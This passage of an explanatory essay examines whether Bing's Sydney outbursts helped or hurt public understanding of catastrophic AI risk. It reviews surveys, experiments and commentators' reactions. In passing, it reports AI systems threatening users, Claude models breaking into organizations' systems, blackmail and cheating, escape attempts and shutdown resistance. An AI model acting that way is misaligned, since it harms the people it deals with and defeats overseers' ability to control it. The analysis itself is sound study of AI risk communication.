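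Still, 5 percent is low for a supposedly widespread belief. The true share could be higher, because the answers were brief and the researchers coded only what people explicitly wrote. Someone whose first thought was climate change might also have agreed, if asked, that a machine without feelings has no reason to hurt anybody. The share could also be lower, since some of the 17 may only have thought that AI was too stupid to be dangerous. The researchers did not weight this sample, and warned that people may have made up their reasons after deciding how they felt.

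A bigger problem is that Rethink Priorities did not code the comments of people who agreed with the statement. If Sydney gave people the wrong idea of the danger, the mistake should show up mainly among those who fear AI, and skeptics' comments can't show what those people fear. The study is also dated. One participant objected that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably, a more natural objection in 2023 than today. Pew's open question is the closest newer equivalent, but it covered every kind of risk to society.

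### Feeling and autonomy

The most direct evidence comes from four experiments by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They wanted to separate autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to feel. Stories about AI tend to combine the two.

American participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. An autonomous version could switch itself on, and it once dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. A sentient version felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze and stayed content long afterwards. The comparison versions lacked these abilities. Participants then rated how harmful they thought AI was in general, for example to future generations.

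| Experiment | Participants | Perceived harm when Corion was autonomous | Perceived harm when Corion was sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | No clear difference |
| 4 | 1,451 | Slightly higher | No clear difference |

In the first two experiments, perceived harm rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful every time the researchers tested it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where the description of Corion did not cover autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who hear about a machine with feelings assume that it also acts on its own. Participants in that experiment did rate the sentient Corion as far more autonomous than the unfeeling one. When the researchers specified how autonomous Corion was, its feelings no longer made a clear difference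 to perceived harm.

If this explanation is right, Sydney may have frightened people partly because its declarations of love and anger made it seem able to act for itself. Sydney had very little autonomy, but autonomy does matter to the catastrophe argument, whether or not a machine has feelings. A misleading impression of Sydney could therefore have led people to worry about roughly the right thing.

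The experiments did not test outbursts, though. Corion enjoyed a breeze and never threatened anyone, and an angry machine might well be scarier. In the first two experiments, participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, but not that Corion resented this. The effects on perceived harm were small, and none of the questions the researchers describe was about extinction. They also cite an earlier study in which people found an AI that could both think and feel scarier than one that could only think or only feel.

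These participants came from Prolific too. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between a sample from the site and a nationally representative one. That is a serious problem for a percentage such as Rethink Priorities' 5 percent. It matters less when researchers compare randomly assigned groups, although a different population might react to Corion differently.

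Other research suggests that people don't usually think of machines as emotional. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an early survey in which people rated the minds of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. They rated the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but its capacity for feeling about the same as a dead person's. Later studies generally agree that people attribute less feeling than agency to AI. A machine that can plan but not feel is fairly close to an indifferent optimizer, so many people may have had a partly correct picture of AI before Sydney appeared. Their views may be changing. Pauketat and colleagues cite survey evidence that many people believe sentient AI already exists or will exist before 2030.

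### Machine villains before Sydney

Audiences had known stories about malicious machines for about a century before Microsoft launched its chatbot. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots rebel against humanity after a scientist decides to make some of them more like people. Pauketat and colleagues mention the play as an early sign that people have long considered machines a threat, and note that writers portrayed AIs as villains before any existed.

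Later villains are less consistently emotional. The killer robot in *The Terminator* shows almost no feeling. HAL 9000 stays courteous while it murders most of its crew, though it says it is afraid when the surviving astronaut disconnects it. Someone who learned about AI from films could easily picture a dangerous AI as cold, or as a mixture of cold and emotional.

People were also uneasy about AI before 2023. In the Sentience Institute's 2021 AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, 69 percent of American adults thought AI might harm people in the United States, and 65 percent thought it might harm future generations. The institute found that this sense of threat had grown by 2023, when 48 percent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

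It is hard to tell how much of that unease came from fiction. Only 2.9 percent of Rethink Priorities' skeptics brought up science fiction, typically to dismiss the danger or to explain why other people believed in it. One wrote that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". People whose fears came from films might not know it, and none of these studies tested how watching a film affects people's beliefs.

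### What AI experts know

Specialists don't all know the standard argument either. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those he had emailed. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The abstract gives this as the share who had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 37 percent knew at least a little about it and the other 63 percent had at most heard of it. Field's sample included researchers from the AI safety fellowship that supported his work, so familiarity among AI experts in general may be lower.

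Experts can accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that self-preservation and control drives would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. But this wording is closer to describing a survival instinct than instrumental convergence, in which survival is only a means to a goal. Some of the experts who agreed may have had instrumental convergence in mind, while others may have been thinking of something more like an animal's fear of death.

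Field asked his respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Field suspects that public discussion offers cartoonish versions of the worry, such as the Terminator, while the technical literature is little known even among experts. He found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

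In a much larger survey, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and few put extinction first. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk and 4 percent mentioned alignment and control, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use. These figures don't measure how likely the researchers thought a catastrophe was, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent might still have named misinformation as the bigger worry.

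Even a specialist used film villains as shorthand for the risk of rogue AI. One researcher in the malicious-use group dismissed "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" by comparing it to HAL 9000 and Skynet, and wrote that the problem was how people deploy AI that is far more "stupid".

### Whether Sydney changed anyone's mind

None of these surveys or experiments isolates the effect of Sydney or of similar stories. The YouGov figures on extinction begin in April 2023, too late to compare opinion before and after Sydney. The Sentience Institute's survey covers both periods, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between 2021 and 2023, and either could have made people more worried. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, and that comparable results over a long period are rare.

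Two polls from early 2023 show that before-and-after comparisons can be very misleading. In January, Monmouth University found that 41 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, while 9 percent expected more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities found that 31 percent expected more harm and 48 percent expected more good. Taken literally, these results would mean that Americans' views of AI became much more favorable during the months when Sydney's threats to people were in the news.

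The wording is a more likely explanation. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thought might make people imagine something hostile or frightening. Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, which probably led fewer people to choose the neutral one.

A pollster who happened to ask similar groups the same questions just before and just after a story broke could detect a sudden change in worry. To attribute the change to the story, the pollster would also need to know how opinion had changed among people who never saw it. Those people probably follow the news less and may differ in other ways.

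Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read Sydney's messages to Kevin Roose, an account of Claude's false tip to the police, or an unrelated article. They could then ask everyone how an AI might cause a catastrophe, and whether an AI that was always polite would be safe.

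## Did emotional outbursts hurt or help the communication of catastrophic risk?

Nobody appears to have tested experimentally how Sydney's outbursts affected public understanding of AI risk, so people who argue about it rely on reasoning, personal accounts and experiments with other material. They also mean different things by "helping". The outbursts could have drawn attention to AI risk while giving an inaccurate picture of it. Whether they produced lasting understanding or support is a separate question, since people can be alarmed by something and forget about it within months.

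### The case that Sydney did harm

An angry chatbot is easy to dismiss if you think software has no feelings. Peter Jenks, a reader commenting on an article by AI professor Walsh (2023) on the South African news site Daily Maverick, wrote that this kind of technology only behaves as though it is sentient. He thought anyone who kept that in mind should be "just fascinated and amused". An article on the commentary site Flux similarly argued that there was no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could "form a hostile intent" or get around every effort to contain it.

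An indifferent optimizer needs no hostile intent, which answers half of the Flux argument. The other half, about containment, is a claim about capability, which indifference does not address. Jenks did have other worries about chatbots, and warned that people would start believing what they wrote. The objection was not new. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that accusing people of anthropomorphizing AI was already a "classic response" to talk of its risks, so Sydney probably just gave skeptics a better example.

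Outbursts can also make consciousness seem like the thing to watch for. Rufus Griscom, who interviewed Kevin Roose on the podcast The Next Big Idea, recalled that the transcript made many people wonder whether Sydney was sentient. Readers who decide it wasn't may see nothing to fear until a machine becomes conscious. Sympathy is also possible among those who suspect it was. Griscom mentioned internet trolls who blamed Roose for killing their girlfriend, and the novelist Mary Gaitskill wrote that Sydney's voice "touched me" and that she fantasized about comforting it, though her more rational mind considered this foolish.

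Roose drew the opposite conclusion. He told Griscom that people expect to start worrying when an AI becomes sentient and turns on them, but that "AI doesn't have to be sentient to be scary". However, unlike most readers of the transcript, he had talked to a number of AI experts by then.

Another complaint is that outbursts draw attention to a system's tone rather than its capabilities, which the argument for catastrophic risk depends on. Sydney was rude but could only search and write. The Claude models that broke into real organizations' systems in 2026 were far more capable and apparently expressed no anger. A weak, bad-tempered chatbot can even make the warning about catastrophe look silly. One reader of the writer Erik Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective (2023), suggested in a comment that many people were skeptical about existential risk because they "look at bing or whatever"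 and judge by that.

Sydney's insults were evidence of a more important problem, that Microsoft could not reliably control its product. The company had asked for a positive and entertaining chatbot and got one that insulted people. But readers had to make that connection themselves, and it is easier to remember that the chatbot was rude.

If people judge danger by outbursts, they may think it has passed when the outbursts stop. Karnofsky warned in 2023 that making Bing less weird might give false reassurance. A polite conversation is much more reassuring to someone who expects dangerous AI to have outbursts. Suppose someone puts the chance that a new model has harmful aims at 20 percent, then talks to it and finds it polite, and that harmless models are polite in 99 percent of conversations. If this person expects a model with harmful aims to be polite in only 30 percent, their estimate should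 fall to about 7 percent. If they expect such a model to be polite in 95 percent, it should fall only to about 19 percent.

In remarks reported by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that teaching a system to talk a certain way is fundamentally different from having it act that way once it is smarter than you. Still, some fixes are real progress, and retraining Gemma seems to have changed more than its wording. It is also unclear whether the public was falsely reassured. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polling fell between April 2023 and late 2024, but it had mostly recovered by June 2025, and YouGov did not ask people for their reasons.

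### The case that Sydney helped

The standard argument for catastrophic AI risk takes some work to follow. A listener has to imagine a machine that doesn't exist yet, give it a goal, and see why almost any goal would be a reason to resist a shutdown. By contrast, people only had to read a few of Sydney's messages to be disturbed. *Bing's chatbot is really scary* (2023), a post on the conservative American political blog Hot Air, called the chatbot a "silicon stalker" that was ready for a film about the end of the world. Sydney drew attention from well outside the usual audience for AI safety, though a film reference doesn't explain much about the risk.

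The episode also showed that developers could not predict what their product would do. Karnofsky made this point about Bing, then warned that nobody could say whether such systems wanted anything, and that future ones might be powerful enough to defeat humanity if they aimed to. His argument for catastrophic risk started from Bing's strange behavior but did not rely on the chatbot's anger. Roose was similarly troubled that when you asked Microsoft why the chatbot behaved that way, "they just can't tell you".

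The surprise was partly avoidable, though, since users in India had apparently run into the same behavior months earlier. Readers who learned this might reasonably conclude that Microsoft had been careless and that better testing would solve the problem. But better testing might not have explained the hostility or shown how a much more capable model would behave.

Mowshowitz also thought the timing might be lucky. He had worried that AI systems would appear to do what people asked until they were too powerful to stop. Sydney could frighten ordinary people while it was still "Mostly Harmless", and shutting it off would have worked even if it had somehow begun to hunt down users. He hoped Sydney would act as a fire alarm, but feared that companies would respond by hiding later warnings.

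A commenter called Julian tried to comfort the anxious poster of *Huh Bing thing got me real anxious about AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, by suggesting that Bing's aggressive replies might be good for raising awareness. Julian was "far more scared" of bad behavior that stayed hidden until things got really bad. Another commenter advised the poster to stop reading about the subject unless they worked in AI research. That was probably sensible advice for someone in distress, but a campaign about AI risk would lose a potential supporter if the poster took it.

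A fire alarm works because people already know what to do when they hear one. Mowshowitz admitted that he could not recommend any company, charity or policy that would solve the problem, so even readers whom Sydney convinced could do little except warn others.

### People who changed their minds

Roose told Griscom that his experience with Bing was "one of the biggest changes of opinion I've had in my career". In his earlier column, which also ran as The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), he wrote that Bing had replaced Google as his favorite search engine, but that a week later he had changed his mind. By the time of the podcast, he was worrying that a chatbot might egg on someone lonely, depressed or violent. He also thought AI could disrupt society in many ways even if it "never gets any better", whereas the catastrophe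 argument depends on AI getting much better.

Ben Thompson had been writing about Bing's factual errors, but within a day he decided that the entire focus on facts was "missing the point" (Stratechery, 2023). He was fascinated as well as disturbed. He compared coaxing Sydney out from behind Bing's rules to playing the video game *Hades*, and found it well worth the effort.

Other reports of changed minds are secondhand. According to Mowshowitz, a commentator he called Derek first thought AI was incredible, then that it was a machine for creating bullshit, then that it was a mix of both, and finally felt "utter terror". Mowshowitz also reported that Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, found Sydney pretty alarming. Hoel went further in The Intrinsic Perspective's *I am Bing, and I am evil*, using the outbursts to argue that AI threatened the whole species, as nuclear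 weapons and climate change do.

The writer Mike Solana was unimpressed. Like Mowshowitz, he thought Roose had coaxed the story out of the chatbot with techniques reporters use on people. Mowshowitz, though pessimistic about AI, thought the shadow-self speech was simply a good answer to the question. The outbursts failed to frighten Solana and Jenks, but neither is an example of someone they put off. Neither man said he had been worried about AI catastrophe until Sydney made the idea look ridiculous.

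These accounts are good evidence that Sydney got attention but poor evidence of how often it changed people's minds, because people who were unmoved had less reason to write about it. They also suggest that people drew different lessons from it; Willison's was about manipulation.

### Tests of warnings and wording

Experiments can avoid the bias that comes from studying only people who chose to write, but the three main ones tested warnings about extinction or wording that makes AI sound human. None of them showed people an angry or lovesick chatbot.

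*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging result for people who want to talk about extinction. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. It tested 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

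The theme of jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They add that films such as *The Terminator* help people imagine losing control of AI, but can make the subject seem to belong with superhero villains. A chatbot that talks like a superhero villain could have both effects.

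This kind of test measures relative appeal, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. Choosing a message is also much easier than contacting a politician. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups and were arguing for the approach that won, although that doesn't make their ranking wrong.

In one mental health message, which was a little like a Sydney story, the speaker said that AI had been "a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real. The message did so badly that it lowered the average for its theme. Without it, people would have chosen the mental health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. A vivid encounter with a chatbot is therefore not automatically persuasive, though a one-sentence message is hardly a fair test of how persuasive a two-hour conversation would be.

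Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the public warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when stories about chatbots and suicide became prominent. If those stories caused the increase, emotional conversations with chatbots can interest people in policy when the harm is real and close to their own lives, though the harm in this case was not extinction.

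Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about problems such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would be more alike.

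The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose by 0.31 in the third experiment, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

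The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is somewhat too strong, because the finding concerns individuals and does not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out.

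The review also says that humanlike descriptions may make speculative machine minds easier to picture, but that their causal role needs more research. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analyzing responses from 815 Americans. Most had read a packet of seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, and half of the packets used humanlike language. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

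Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, losing control of AI, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. When the results for both kinds of technology were combined, the evidence favored little or no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This counts against the idea that a few humanlike verbs in an article quickly distort people's views. But Sydney's "I want to be alive" is much stronger than a journalist's use of "think", and effects could build up over months of reading.

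A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risks. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The excerpts clearly made people view AI's effect on society more negatively (Bayes factor about 147,000), and the evidence also favored a drop in confidence in safety testing (37). The result was inconclusive for fear of losing control of AI, the measure closest to the catastrophe argument. The questions about control and testing were different before and after the reading, so those two comparisons are rough.

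Those readers also later used more humanlike language to describe a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7, which is usually considered weak. If the effect is real, a warning about catastrophe that never mentions an outburst can still encourage people to think of AI as humanlike.

Stories can also move people without helping them understand a cause. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people write personal stories about the effects of distant policies. In one study, on science funding, 13 percent of the responses about the tool's failures described focusing on a personal predicament instead of the policy. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that stories change social attitudes best when they stay connected to credible and typical causes. Readers of Roose's column could easily remember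 his marriage and forget how developers train a language model.

### How advocates explain the risk now

In September 2025, Yudkowsky appeared on Hard Fork, the podcast co-hosted by Roose, to whom Sydney had declared its love two and a half years earlier. According to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky said that something "very, very powerful and indifferent to you" tends to wipe you out "on purpose or as a side effect", an explanation that does not require an AI to feel anything.

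Yudkowsky made the argument in more steps on the Modern Wisdom podcast that October. *Foyle's Shortform* collects quotations that an AI extracted from the transcript. Yudkowsky began with people who can't see how a machine, "like a more powerful toaster oven", could decide to threaten anyone. He then said that chatbots had driven some users insane, and that if a friend told such a user to get some sleep, the chatbot would explain why the friend was wrong. He said that nobody knew whether this was a real internal preference, but that from the outside it looked like one, as a thermostat's behavior does when it keeps a room at a particular temperature. He next described a smarter machine with preferences of its own that "doesn't particularly care if you live or die", and finally a very powerful one.

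The thermostat is a useful example because nobody thinks it has feelings. But it has a goal only in a loose sense, and the argument for catastrophe depends on a system that plans. Yudkowsky later described planning when he said that an AI running in human data centers would avoid behavior that made people switch it off. A listener could miss that he had moved from a machine that keeps a state steady to one that plans how to reach a goal.

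Nate Soares said on Clearer Thinking that an AI trying to escape in a laboratory can be "kind of cute" at the moment because it isn't close to succeeding. He argued that the same odd drives would become deadly if developers kept making such systems smarter. Every's *AI Doomsday For People Who Don’t Wear Fedoras* began with training instead. It argued that if developers build something by trial and error, they can only control it by trial and error, which doesn't work when a single error could be fatal.

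Explanations that start from indifference have their own problems. Yudkowsky compared people's future to that of orangutans, which most humans wish well even though humans still clear their forests for palm oil. The comparison is vivid and does not involve hatred. However, people who wish orangutans well are not indifferent to them. They care a little about orangutans but more about other things, and orangutans still exist. The comparison supports a warning about neglect better than it supports Yudkowsky's forecast that everyone will die.

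A more accurate picture doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky accepted that his and Soares's book might turn some people off. Stephen Marche was one of them, and in the New York Times he compared reading it to listening to annoying college students trying mushrooms for the first time. Albergotti explained that the book does not predict a struggle like the one in *The Terminator*, but he still thought extinction was probably very unlikely and complained that the argument could not be disproved. He praised the book's account of how little anyone understands about these models, which is nearly the same lesson Karnofsky had used Bing to teach.

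A Lawfare review of the book called its central thesis unproven. It listed three open questions: how hard it is to make AI aim at what people want, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Explaining indifference shows why a catastrophe wouldn't require hatred, but this is a much smaller claim and doesn't help answer any of those questions.

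| | Starting from an outburst | Starting from indifference |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener can picture | A real product and its messages | An imagined machine, or people clearing a forest |
| What it explains well | Developers may not be able to predict or control what they build | Serious harm does not require hatred |
| Likely misunderstanding | Danger requires feelings, and polite AI is safe | AI will certainly be single-minded, and its personality is irrelevant |
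| What the speaker must add | How a calm system could have harmful aims | Why anyone would build such a system, and how it could succeed |

Someone explaining catastrophic risk can start with Sydney by saying that Microsoft wanted a cheerful search assistant, got one that threatened people, and could not explain why. A listener who remembers only this example will mainly have learned to be wary of rude software, so the speaker should next describe a polite and far more capable system whose aims are just as unplanned.

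Someone who explains the risk by starting from an AI's indifference to people has to be careful not to dismiss emotion altogether. Amodei thinks harmful personalities could themselves lead to catastrophe, and Anthropic found that a representation of desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail and cheat. An engineer who had learned only that feelings are irrelevant might ignore a rise in that representation's activity.
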